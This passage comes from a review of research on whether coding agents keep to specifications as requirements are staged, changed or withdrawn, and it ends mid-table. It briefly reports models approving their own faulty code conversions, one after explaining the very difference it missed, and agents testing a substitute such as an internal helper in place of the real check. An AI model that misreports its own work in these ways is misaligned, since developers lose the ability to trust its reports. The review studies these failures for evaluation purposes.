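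A more forceful prompt didn't help. It described the function's behaviour as a contract that other software depended on, but didn't specify what that behaviour was. This prompt had the highest overall rate of changes, at about 32%, compared with 19% for a direct instruction. The researchers suggest that it encouraged more elaborate rewrites.

Asking the same model to check its conversions was also unreliable. Models approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions of the semantic traps. One model approved all of its faulty conversions, in one case after correctly explaining that the two versions of Python divide integers differently.

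### How the risk builds up over ten edits

If every edit has a 7% chance of silently changing behaviour, and the edits are independent, the chance of at least one change in ten edits is

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

A risk that looks small for one edit rises to slightly over 50% across ten, assuming the edits are independent. But they aren't independent, and the study's own results show why.

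The 7% is an average over very different models. Two of the 11 changed behaviour in 38.3% and 28.3% of control attempts, three did so in between 1.7% and 5.0%, and six never did. A developer usually makes successive edits with the same model, so each edit carries that model's risk rather than the average. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging the results gives about 25%, half the original estimate. The formula gives 99% for the worst model and zero for the six with no observed changes. But each model made only 60 control attempts, so a true risk of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

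The risk also depends on the code. Models tended to fail on the same functions, with an average correlation of 0.52 between their failure rates. Ten edits are much riskier for code that divides integers than for code that joins strings.

Successive edits also affect each other, because a mistake in the third edit becomes part of the code that the fourth starts from. A later edit may build on the mistake or reverse it. The formula gives the chance that behaviour changes at some point, not the chance that the final program is wrong. In some of the cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues found, the program alternated between correct and incorrect versions.

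The modernisation study tested separate conversions of functions no longer than ten lines, so it can't show how these effects combine. An edit to a real repository may touch far more code, which could raise the risk per edit above 7%. But tests run after each edit could catch some of the changes before the next edit builds on them.

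## What happens when requirements arrive or change in steps?

Suppose a developer asks for a rate limiter in four messages. The developer first sets a limit of 60 requests a minute, then asks for rejected requests to count towards it, then withdraws that rule, and finally raises the limit to 100. The final requirements fit on one line: 100 requests a minute, and rejected requests don't count.

An agent that received only that line would have less to work out and would leave no code behind from the withdrawn rule. But for a larger program, several small requests may be easier to carry out than one long specification. Results differ on which effect is stronger, partly because some experiments test requirements that only add to earlier ones, while others test requirements that replace or cancel them.

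### A design disclosed over 60 requests

In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested gradual disclosure with Claude Code and Codex. They took 20 machine-learning papers from two 2025 conferences and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break the papers' methods into 371 components that a judge could check in the code, such as an equation or a connection between two modules.

The same model wrote a script of about 60 coding requests for each paper, starting from a deliberately vague idea and refining it over 10 to 20 versions of the project until it matched the published method. In one condition, the agent received the requests one at a time and never saw the paper. In the control, it received the complete paper in a single prompt. Each of the two agents worked on all 20 papers in both conditions, for a total of 80 runs.

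A language model then scored every component in the final code from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful in both formulation and structure). On a sample of 120 components, its scores matched those of two human annotators exactly in 91.7% and 86.7% of cases. The researchers combined two measures:

- **Mean component faithfulness (MCF)** is the average component score, from 0 to 4.
- **Dependency integration ratio (DIR)** is the share of the public functions and other names in standalone modules that the integrated program actually reuses, from 0 to 1.

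The overall score gives them equal weight:

*IF50* = ½ × (*MCF* / 4) + ½ × *DIR*

The loss from gradual disclosure, which they call SLUMP, is the difference between the final repositories on any such measure *F*:

*SLUMP* = *F*(single prompt) − *F*(gradual disclosure)

| Agent and condition | MCF | DIR | IF50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, single prompt | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, gradual | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
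| Codex, single prompt | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, gradual | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

When requirements arrived in steps instead of in a single prompt, *IF50* was 0.116 lower for Claude Code and 0.071 lower for Codex. The single prompt did better on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and on 14 with Codex. Codex implemented individual components equally well in both conditions, so its whole loss came from reusing about half as much of its earlier code. Claude Code did worse on both component implementation and code reuse.

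In one task, the agent was building a model of large biomolecules. By request 40 of 97, the conversation had settled how the model should update three streams of data. The agent built this in a separate module, but its final program bypassed the module and left out one of the updates. When it had the paper from the start, it kept all three. The agent had understood the requirement but lost it while combining the parts. Its own tests were little help in detecting such losses, since their pass rate had a low correlation with *IF50*.

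However, the comparison changes how explicitly the requirements are stated as well as when they arrive. Yan and colleagues found that an agent could infer 99.4% of the components at least weakly from the conversations, but the requests stated only 66.6% of them explicitly. Some of the loss may therefore come from vaguer text rather than gradual disclosure. Yan and colleagues also scored only the final repositories, so the experiment can't show when the losses occurred.

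### Staged requests that beat a full specification

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks, each with two to eight stages, in 34 existing repositories. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for example, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for connectors that reroute when someone drags a shape. Every requirement stays in force until the end of the task.

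The team ran 12 models, all in Claude Code, under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent gets all the requirements at the start and has one coding session.
- **Staged:** the agent gets an initial request, then further requirements as it goes along, in the same workspace and conversation.
- **Staged with correction:** the user also reports failures of requirements already stated, and the agent can make up to two corrective revisions per stage.

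A task counts as complete only if the final program passes the tests for every requirement and still does what the repository did before. These are the completion rates for four of the models and for all 12 together:

| Model | Full | Staged | Staged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
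| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All 12 models completed more tasks with staged requests than with the full specification. But the staged runs had two other advantages. The agent got a new coding session with each request, and it could tell from a request that the feature was missing or incomplete, because the evaluator first tested the current program and left out anything that already worked. A fairer control would give the agent the full specification and then the same number of further sessions. Correction produced an additional gain, which shows the value of feedback rather than of staging, and raised token use by 47.2%.

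Staging also didn't protect earlier work. In the condition with correction, agents' first responses implemented 77.3% of the requirements that contained new information. But of the requirements that had passed and could be checked again, 11.4% failed a later check. Agents fully repaired only 15.4% of failed stages within two revisions. In 75.3% of unsuccessful runs, the agent skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute, such as an internal helper function.

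### Why the two results differ

Any design that behaves correctly passes FeatureLoop's tests, while *IF50* also scores agents on reusing earlier modules. An agent that rewrites a module instead of reusing it loses points on *DIR* but can still pass every FeatureLoop test. The Codex results in particular are compatible with Feng and colleagues' findings, because gradual disclosure barely changed how well Codex implemented each component.

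The number and quality of the requests also differ. FeatureLoop adds requirements in at most eight stages and bases each request on a written description of the expected behaviour. Yan and colleagues' scripts use about 60 requests, which start vague and include alternatives that are later dropped. Extra opportunities to work can't be the whole explanation, because Yan and colleagues' agents also had many more turns under gradual disclosure and still did worse.

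A few explicit stages may therefore work better than one large request, but dozens of vague ones work worse than a complete document. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show at what point splitting requirements into stages stops helping.

### The same requirements by different routes

In both experiments, the agent wrote code between requests, so the result could depend on its earlier code as well as on the order of the messages. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the earlier code by having agents read the whole request history before starting work on a fresh copy of the repository.

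The team built five tasks from pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in public Python repositories. One task concerns a function that looks up secrets such as passwords. In the final requirements, the function must raise an error if a required secret is missing, and return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. For each task, the team wrote several histories that end in the same requirements, and two reviewers independently confirmed that the final requirements matched.

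Seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each ran in two harnesses, making 14 configurations. Each configuration attempted every history three times. Of 1,470 planned runs, 1,194 gave a usable result.

| History | What the messages do | Success rate | Failures among 100 groups where direct succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | State the final requirements once | 78.8% | – |
| Duplicate | State them, then repeat them | 75.8% | 19 |
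| Split | State some, then the rest | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | Ask for the old behaviour, then replace it | 81.1% | 8 |
| Cancellation | Add a temporary requirement, then withdraw it | 80.3% | 13 |

The four indirect histories averaged 78.7%, almost the same as the direct one. The averages suggest that the history made no difference.

For the last column, Wu and colleagues grouped runs with the same task, model, harness and repeat number. The agent succeeded on the direct history in 100 of the groups with complete results, but in 35 of those 100 it failed on at least one other history. Averages can hide these failures because in some other groups the agent failed on the direct history and succeeded on another, which offsets them.

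Random variation could explain much of the 35%, though. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success whichever history it receives. Its chance of failing on at least one of four further runs is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

even though the history has no effect on it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs remain random, and that their control conditions don't provide a baseline for this measure. Running the direct history four more times would provide one.

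The pattern of failures also gives little sign that replaced requirements confused the agents. Agents failed most often under simple repetition and least often under explicit replacement, although the order varied between repeats. With only five tasks, the experiment can't rule out an effect on some kinds of software. The failures matter to developers whatever their cause, because one success on clearly stated requirements doesn't show that the agent will succeed again.

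### Building on its own code

In *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent again builds on its own earlier code, keeping the same workspace and session throughout. The 26 tasks have five to 15 rounds each, 227 in total. Every task includes at least one correction of earlier behaviour and one requirement that conflicts with an earlier one. The tests after each round cover every requirement still in force. If the agent fails a round, the attempt ends and all later rounds score zero.

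The main score, MT@4, is the share of rounds that at least one of four attempts passes, averaged over the tasks. For comparison, the team also measured SR, a single-round score in which the agent starts each round from a reference solution to all earlier rounds.

For 12 of the 13 agents, SR was 21.9 to 39.5 points higher than MT@4. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest MT@4, at 54.0, and an SR of 76.7. Opus 4.6 had the highest SR, at 78.9, and an MT@4 of 44.0. The average MT@4 pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth, while SR stayed between 52% and 57% from the third round to the eighth.

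Shen and colleagues conclude that the state of the agent's accumulated code drives much of the decline. Some of it, however, follows from the scoring rule. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing any round, regardless of its earlier code, would get through eight rounds in 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of attempts. With four independent attempts, its chance of doing so at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)⁴ ≈ 0.52.

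Its SR would still be 80%, so a 28-point gap in the eighth round can arise even if the quality of the earlier code has no effect.

The kind of change also mattered. In EvoCode-Bench, agents passed 43.2% of the early rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected it and 25.0% of those that introduced a conflict. In SpecPath, by contrast, replacing a requirement did no visible harm. This may be because SpecPath's agents hadn't yet written any code for the old requirement, whereas EvoCode-Bench's agents had to find and change code they had already written. The tasks and scoring also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

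### Withdrawn requirements and longer conversations

A conversation in which the user changes requirements is usually longer than one in which the user states them once, so length alone might explain a lower score. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested this with 125 tasks that included programming, maths and database queries. They gave Qwen3.5-122B each task in three ways:

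- In a single message, the model scored 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In a control conversation, the user stated the final requirements first and then sent neutral confirmations that nothing had changed. The score was 0.734.
- In a conversation with the same number of turns, the user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. The score was 0.469.

The score was 0.044 points lower in the longer conversation without changes (the control), and a further 0.265 lower in the one with changes. The model solved all 20 programming tasks in the control and half of them when the requirements changed. The control removes the changes but also puts every requirement in the first message, so the difference of 0.265 combines the effects of gradual arrival and revision. It shows that length isn't the main problem, but doesn't measure the effect of withdrawn requirements alone. The tasks also didn't involve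 editing a repository.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced changes while agents were working in real repositories. They saved each agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once with a change and once without. Success after a change means meeting the current requirements, including any new ones, and preserving work that is still valid, but not satisfying requirements the user has withdrawn.

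All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. But only one of the benchmark's 12 kinds of change revises the goal. Most affect code, tools or the evidence available to the agent. The changed runs also had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent looked at the current state before its first edit after the change. The overall fall is therefore a poor estimate of the harm from withdrawn requirements.

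### Does one current document help?

A developer or a tool can rewrite all the settled requirements into one current document and leave out everything withdrawn. For the rate limiter, the document would contain the line about 100 requests a minute instead of the four messages. Keeping such a document up to date is a separate problem for real projects. Even when it is up to date, the evidence that it helps is mixed:

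| Experiment | What the agent produces between steps | Complete statement compared with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Code | Complete statement better |
| Feng and colleagues | Code | Steps better |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing | No difference on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat replies | Complete statement better |

The strongest evidence in favour comes from ProjectGuard, a tool Yan and colleagues built to reduce the loss they had measured. It keeps two records outside the chat. One lists the design decisions the user has settled, but not proposals the user never adopted. The other maps the code's files, public names and interfaces. Before each request, ProjectGuard uses both to write the agent a brief on the relevant decisions and the modules to preserve or revise. When the context window is likely to run short, it starts a new session with a summary of the project.

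On Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised *MCF* from 2.718 to 3.000. The share of the loss that it recovered was

(3.000 − 2.718) / (3.031 − 2.718) ≈ 0.90.

The number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181 out of 371. The 90% recovery applies only to how well Claude Code implemented the components. Codex had almost no such loss to recover, but with ProjectGuard its *DIR* improved on 15 of 19 papers, by an average of 76% in relative terms.

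A written record of decisions is only one part of ProjectGuard, and the researchers didn't test the parts separately. The map of the code may account for much of the improvement in reuse, and the new sessions may help by removing old conversation.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the record itself. Their system, StateForge, uses a model to update a list of active requirements after each message. StateForge deletes anything the user has withdrawn, along with any conclusions based on it, and gives the list to the model that solves the task. On conversations with changing requirements, this raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467, compared with 0.354 for ordinary summarisation and 0.392 for compaction.

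The format of the record may matter little. With the same number of model calls and tokens, a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, too small a difference to show that either is better. Accuracy mattered more, since supplying the exact final requirements raised the score to 0.549 in the original comparison. If an automatic tool misses that a requirement was withdrawn, the record it gives the agent will be wrong.

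Even exact requirements left the score well below the 0.778 for a single message, because the model still had the old conversation in its context. Similarly, in an experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o did better with a list of requirements in a fresh conversation than at the end of an old one. Huang and colleagues gave five coding-agent systems a notice of the change, then added a view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps added 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points to the rate at which the systems succeeded both with and without the change. Removing the old conversation made the largest difference in four of the five systems, but the final rates were only 10.89% to 17.54%.

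EvoCode-Bench offers a more direct comparison of files with chat messages. In four of its tasks, the lasting requirements are in project documents such as specifications or AGENTS.md. In six, the user gives a detailed specification in every round, and in the other 16, the user starts with a detailed request and then sends short follow-ups. These are the MT@4 scores for the top four agents and the average for all 13:

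| Agent | Requirements in documents | Detailed messages | Short follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 42.6 | 51.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.4 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| All 13 agents | 50.1 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

Agents did much better on the tasks with documents, and no better with detailed messages than with short ones. This would fit the idea that a lasting document helps more than a detailed chat, but the tasks themselves differed, and a single one of the four can change an agent's average by up to 25 points. The tasks with documents also had slightly fewer rounds on average, which helps when one failure ends the attempt. Shen and colleagues warn against treating these groups as stable rankings.

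SpecPath provides the best evidence against a large benefit from a current document. Its direct history is in effect a perfect current document, and agents did no better with it on average than with histories that included repeated, replaced or withdrawn requirements. But the histories were simple, and the agents hadn't started coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents keep a ledger marking each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, but haven't tested this.

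A consolidated document therefore seems most useful after a long or confusing conversation, especially if the agent reads it in a new session. Work can still proceed in stages. ProjectGuard's users still made about 60 separate requests, and Claude Code implemented the components almost as well as when it had the whole paper from the start.

Consolidation can also leave old behaviour in place. If the agent has already written code to count rejected requests, it may keep that code after the rule is deleted from the specification because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the absence of a requirement isn't automatically a prohibition. The specification should state the new behaviour, "rejected requests don't count towards the limit", and a test should check it.

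## Why should a finer specification leave the agent fewer choices?

Even a current, consistent document leaves the agent to decide whatever it doesn't mention. Of the six decisions compared earlier for the rate limiter, the file-level text settles one and the micro-level text settles four. If each open decision had two possible answers, 2⁵ = 32 limiters would satisfy the file-level text, but only 2² = 4 would satisfy the micro-level text.

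In *Skeleton Coding*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a formal argument about how many tests a developer must supply before an agent is likely to write an acceptable program. They conclude that the number depends on the structure of the code, which the agent usually chooses.

### Possible programs and acceptable ones

Let *H* be the set of programs the agent could write for a task, and *G* the subset the developer would accept. The agent is more likely to write some of these programs than others, and *p*₀ is the probability of each when the agent has only the task description. An end-to-end test pairs an input with the correct output and eliminates every program that gives a different output for that input. For a set of tests *D*, *p*₀(*G* | *D*) is the probability that a program is acceptable if it passes every test in *D*.

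The minimum number of tests is then

*N*_δ = min{|*D*| : *p*₀(*G* | *D*) ≥ 1 − *δ*},

where |*D*| is the number of tests in the set and *δ* is the risk of failure that the developer will tolerate. With *δ* = 0.05, *N*_δ is the size of the smallest set of tests that makes success at least 95% likely.

A skeleton is a code-like structural specification. It declares the data types, modules, permitted calls and function signatures but leaves the function bodies empty. It works at module level, and also at micro level when each function has a contract. Fixing a skeleton *S* limits the agent to *H*_S, the programs with that structure, and changes the minimum number of tests to *N*_δ(*S*).

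Without a skeleton, the agent's chance of success is an average over the structures it might choose, weighted by the probability of each:

*p*₀(*G* | *D*) = Σ_S *p*₀(*S* | *D*) × *p*_S(*G* | *D*)

A skeleton fixes one structure, so it replaces this average with the term for that structure. This helps if the structure does better than the average and hurts if it does worse. If no acceptable program has that structure, the agent cannot produce one while following the skeleton, however many tests are added.

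### Two structures for one function

Theorem 2.1 concerns a parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its *d* input bits are 1, and otherwise returns 0. With *d* = 3, there are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111.

One way to write the function, the exception structure, computes parity correctly but may include a special branch that gives the wrong answer for one input other than 000. This allows eight programs, one correct and seven that each fail on a different input. Another way, the selection structure, uses a subset of the three bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This also allows eight programs, one for each subset, and only the program that uses all three bits is correct. The theorem treats the eight programs within each structure as equally likely.

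Under the exception structure, a test exposes a faulty branch only if it uses that branch's input. Each test eliminates at most one program, so the developer needs all seven tests. Under the selection structure, a test on 100 shows whether the program uses the first bit, and tests on 010 and 001 do the same for the second and third, so three tests are enough. For *d* bits, the developer needs 2^*d* − 1 tests under the exception structure and *d* under the selection structure. With 20 bits, that is 1,048,575 tests compared with 20.

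If a developer writes the three tests that suffice for the selection structure but the agent chooses the exception structure, the tests eliminate only three of the seven faulty programs. Four faulty programs and the correct one remain, so the chance of success is 1 in 5. The developer can't tell from the tests alone that they are inadequate.

The tests also don't make the agent more likely to choose the structure they suit. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either structure. Five programs with the exception structure pass the three tests, but only one with the selection structure does. A program that passes therefore has the exception structure with probability 5/6, and is correct with probability 2/6, or 1 in 3. If a developer imposed the exception structure, the chance would fall to 1 in 5, so a badly chosen skeleton can be worse than none.

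### Faults that outputs hide

Theorem 2.2 addresses granularity more directly because it compares tests of a whole program with tests of its parts. The program is a chain of *n* stages. Each stage reads one input bit and the previous stage's bit, then passes on a new bit. The last stage's bit is the output, and the correct program always returns 0.

With *n* = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. The theorem assumes a 50% chance that the agent writes the correct program and spreads the other 50% equally over 1,024 faulty ones. Each faulty program returns 1 for one particular input and 0 for all others, because a wrong bit at any stage sets the carried bit to 0 and later stages keep it there.

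An end-to-end test eliminates only the lock that opens on that input, so certainty requires 1,024 tests. After *m* different tests, the chance that the program is correct is

1 / (2 − *m*/1024).

Even 512 tests raise the probability only from 50% to 67%, and reaching 90% takes 911. A local test gives a single stage both of its input bits and checks the bit that the stage passes on. Each stage has only four possible input combinations, so 40 local tests, four for each of the 10 stages, are enough to determine what the whole program does.

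Faults in the rate limiter can similarly go unnoticed. If the agent forgets to cap the refill, an idle client's balance grows beyond capacity. A test that checks only whether the service allows requests will miss this unless a client waits and then tries to use more tokens than the capacity. But the module-level text requires `allow` to return a `remaining` field. With a capacity of 5 and a refill of one token a second, a test can start with a full bucket, wait ten seconds, request one token and check that 4 remain. The faulty version would return 14.

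Theorem 2.4 divides the total number of tests into local tests for each component and compatibility tests for the whole program. The developer can omit the compatibility tests only if every combination of acceptable components is acceptable. The limiter on two servers fails this condition because each copy satisfies its module-level specification, but the service as a whole can still exceed its limit. A fine specification may therefore still need a broad one for the whole program.

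Both theorems use probabilities chosen to produce a large difference. A trained model would rarely add an arbitrary exception to a parity function. If it wrote the correct program 95% of the time under the exception structure, the developer could accept a 5% risk and supply no tests.

Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 2.2 doesn't give a bound for every prior distribution. They also describe a benign case in which changing the carried bit always changes the next one, so no stage can hide an earlier fault. In that case, 11 end-to-end tests are enough for the ten-stage program, fewer than the 40 local tests. The theorems prove that structure can save an exponential number of tests, but not that it usually does. They also report experiments in which skeletons reduced test errors, but these can't show how often real programs resemble the lock.

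### Requirements that don't show in outputs

The module-level text allows the rate limiter to import only the standard library. A version that imports a third-party package could still answer every request correctly, so no test of its answers would reveal the forbidden import.

Proposition 2.3 puts a limit on what tests can achieve in such cases. Let [*h*₀] be the programs that behave exactly like a correct reference program, and suppose the developer would accept only some of them. For any set of tests,

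*p*_S(*G* | *D*) ≤ *p*_S(*G*) / *p*_S([*h*₀]).

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of writing a limiter that behaves correctly, and a 30% chance of writing one that also avoids third-party packages. Tests can raise its chance of doing both to at most 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, because every program that behaves correctly passes them, including those that use third-party packages.

Golatkar and colleagues conclude that the developer can improve the odds only by specifying a skeleton. This is true within their model, where the only other tool is a test of outputs. In practice, a script that scans the import lines would also enforce the rule, even if the agent ignored the skeleton, though somebody has to write the requirement down in both cases.

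### Adding specifications round by round

The theorems treat a specification as a filter. Under Bayes' rule, conditioning on a specification removes every program that violates it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Putting the specification in a prompt does not remove those programs, because the model can still generate code that violates it. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, failure to follow a clear instruction was the most common cause of misalignment.

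Golatkar and colleagues recognise this difference, citing Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024). *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, the cited paper, tested whether models have a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. The learner's predictions shouldn't change on average when it adds data points it generated itself, because they contain no new information. In experiments with models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, the property held over short sequences but failed over longer ones. A coding agent that mistakes its own earlier guesses for requirements makes a similar error, though the experiments used simple synthetic data rather than code.

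Newer models can do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs from a prompt, but improve drastically when they can reason and run code. In one test, they had to identify fictional protein classes from a series of measurements. The improvement weakens any general claim that models can't update correctly, but calculating probabilities over a list of protein classes is very different from writing a program that satisfies every line of a specification.

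An agent can produce a program that violates its prompt, so adding more specifications in each round doesn't guarantee progress towards an acceptable program. A developer can enforce the specifications by checking each program and rejecting those that fail, but this takes extra attempts. Proposition 3.1 shows why checking components separately takes fewer attempts.

Suppose a program has ten components, and the agent has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. The whole program passes with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so an agent that regenerates everything until it passes will generate about 9.3 programs on average, or 93 components. If it regenerates only the components that fail, it will generate an average of 10/0.8 = 12.5 components.

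The calculation requires fully reliable checks and contracts that together guarantee an acceptable program. It also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts aren't independent when an agent revises its failed code, since the old code can influence the new version.

Proposition 3.2 covers contracts in ordinary prose, where a model may have to judge whether the code complies. If the agent gets a component right with probability *α*, and the judge accepts a wrong component with probability *ε* and never rejects a right one, the chance that an accepted component is right is

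*α* / (*α* + (1 − *α*)*ε*).

With *α* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.1, this is 0.976. For ten independent components, the chance that all are right is 0.976¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

A better judge can reduce *ε* only to the share of violations that the contract's wording permits. The micro-level text for the rate limiter has no rule for a call whose `now` is earlier than the previous call's, so even a perfect judge has no grounds for rejecting what the agent does in that case. More precise wording would provide those grounds, which is a reason to write finer specifications even if the model doesn't obey them automatically. Golatkar and colleagues' experiments used informal contracts, so the case for formally checked ones remains theoretical.

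### Information hiding and contracts

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, made an early case for choosing structure carefully. He compared two designs for a program that generates every rotation of each line of text, by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists the rotations alphabetically. One design made each processing step a module, and every module depended on how the program stored the text, so a change to the storage format would affect them all. The other used information hiding, in which each module hides one design decision from the rest, so the same change would affect only one module.

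Information hiding limits how much of the code an agent has to edit. If the rest of the service uses the rate limiter only through `allow`, the agent can fix the problem with two servers by moving the balances into a shared database, without changing any callers.

Parnas also gives an example of specifying too much. His design fixed the order in which the program produced the rotations, although no other module relied on that order. He called this a design error because it had "unnecessarily restricted the class of systems that we can build". For example, it excluded a version that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start and needed no separate sorting. In Golatkar and colleagues' terms, he had made *H*_S smaller by removing acceptable programs. Removing an agent's choices is useful only when those choices could lead to a program the developer wouldn't want.

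A contract can limit the agent's choices within a single function. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) describes contracts for object-oriented programs. The caller must satisfy the precondition and the function must satisfy the postcondition, so a violation shows which side has the bug. A class invariant is a condition that every public operation must preserve, such as a balance never exceeding capacity.

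Meyer opposes checking the same condition in both a function and its callers, because the redundancy adds complexity. Without a contract, an agent could check for negative costs in `allow`, in its callers, in both or in neither, whereas a contract leaves it one option. A contract also prevents the function from imposing extra conditions on callers, such as requiring clients to register first.

Meyer's rules for subclasses are also a useful model for later edits. A subclass that redefines a function must accept at least the same inputs and guarantee at least as much about the result. By the same standard, a new version of `allow` could add a field to `Decision` but couldn't drop `remaining`. A developer who wants to drop it must change the contract and check the callers. Eiffel, a programming language based on this theory, can check contracts at run time and raise an exception when one fails.

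### Open decisions across regenerations and edits

If the specification leaves a decision open, an agent may make it differently each time it rebuilds the program. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the point when the model makes such decisions, before any source code exists.

Suppose each open decision has a 0.98 probability of staying the same in the next full regeneration, a number invented for illustration. If the decisions are independent, the probability that all *k* of them stay the same through *r* regenerations is 0.98^(*k* × *r*). With 20 open decisions and five regenerations, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. With five open decisions and the same number of regenerations, it is 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60.

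On average, only about two of the 20 decisions would change at least once over five regenerations, even though the probability that all 20 survive is just 0.13. That probability depends heavily on the assumed chance that a decision survives each regeneration. If that chance were 0.999, all 20 would survive all five about 90% of the time.

Decisions are unlikely to be equally stable or independent in practice. All six of Witchel's agents allowed zero-cost requests, so this choice might stay the same across many regenerations. Structural choices can vary much more. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with identical settings and no design instructions. The amount of hand-written CSS, the code that styles a web page, varied about fifteenfold, while functional scores stayed between 38 and 42.

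An agent that can read existing code has fewer decisions to remake. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) tested rebuilding code changes from specifications on 72 coding tasks at Meta. A language model extracted a specification from each session, and a second agent tried to rebuild the change from it. This agent couldn't see the original conversation or the finished code, but it could read the repository as it was before the change, so the specification could leave out anything the agent could find there, such as naming conventions. The rebuilt versions scored an average of 5.06 out of 6, although language models did part of the scoring.

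The repository didn't supply every missing detail. One specification required different codes for a failed read and a failed delete. The developer's summary of the change omitted this distinction, and an agent working from the summary treated the two failures as the same. The agent's version met three of 12 conditions, while the version built from the extracted specification met all 12.

In ordinary editing, the agent can also read the code from the previous round, and it may leave most of it alone. If each of five edits put only two of the 20 open decisions at risk, the chance that none would change would rise from 0.13 to 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. But in Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 often broke earlier features while adding new ones, even though it could read all its previous code.

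Existing code also preserves wrong guesses. If the first version of the limiter allows zero-cost requests, the tenth version may still allow them, and by then other code may depend on that behaviour. Golatkar and colleagues argue that a lasting skeleton helps by recording which decisions are requirements, so the agent can rewrite the rest instead of adding patches that preserve accidental behaviour. As long as the agent follows the specification, writing a decision there reduces the risk that regeneration will lose a good choice or that editing will make a bad one permanent.

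## Do agents keep to file-level instructions over a session?

A specification limits an agent's choices only if the agent follows it. Much of the evidence on whether agents do comes from studies of context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Some of these studies measure whether the agent obeys the file. Others measure whether the file helps the agent complete the task, which the agent can fail even if it obeys the file perfectly.

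### What developers put in context files

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 public repositories. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex. A typical file had one main heading and six or seven sections. The team read a sample of 332 files and recorded the subjects that each one covered:

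| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Running and writing tests | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as the use of Git | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Most of this is about how to work on the project. For example, a typical file is more likely to include the command for testing the rate limiter than the rule for zero-cost requests.

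The files also tend to grow. Developers changed 59% to 67% of them more than once, depending on the agent. In a sample of 100 later changes, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and no more than 19 removed any.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from 621 versions of context files. Only 58.6% were explicit and described a concrete action, and only 44.0% also left evidence in the project's files. For example, "run the linter" is a clear instruction, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Researchers who look only at code can therefore check whether agents followed fewer than half of the candidates.

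### One rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested one easily checked rule. The context file required every function the agent wrote or changed to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the file, none of 1,669 functions had this comment, so its presence shows that the agent was following the rule.

The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a template for web applications. The agent received one request per session, with no follow-up messages. McMillan varied four features of the context files:

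| Feature | Versions compared | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
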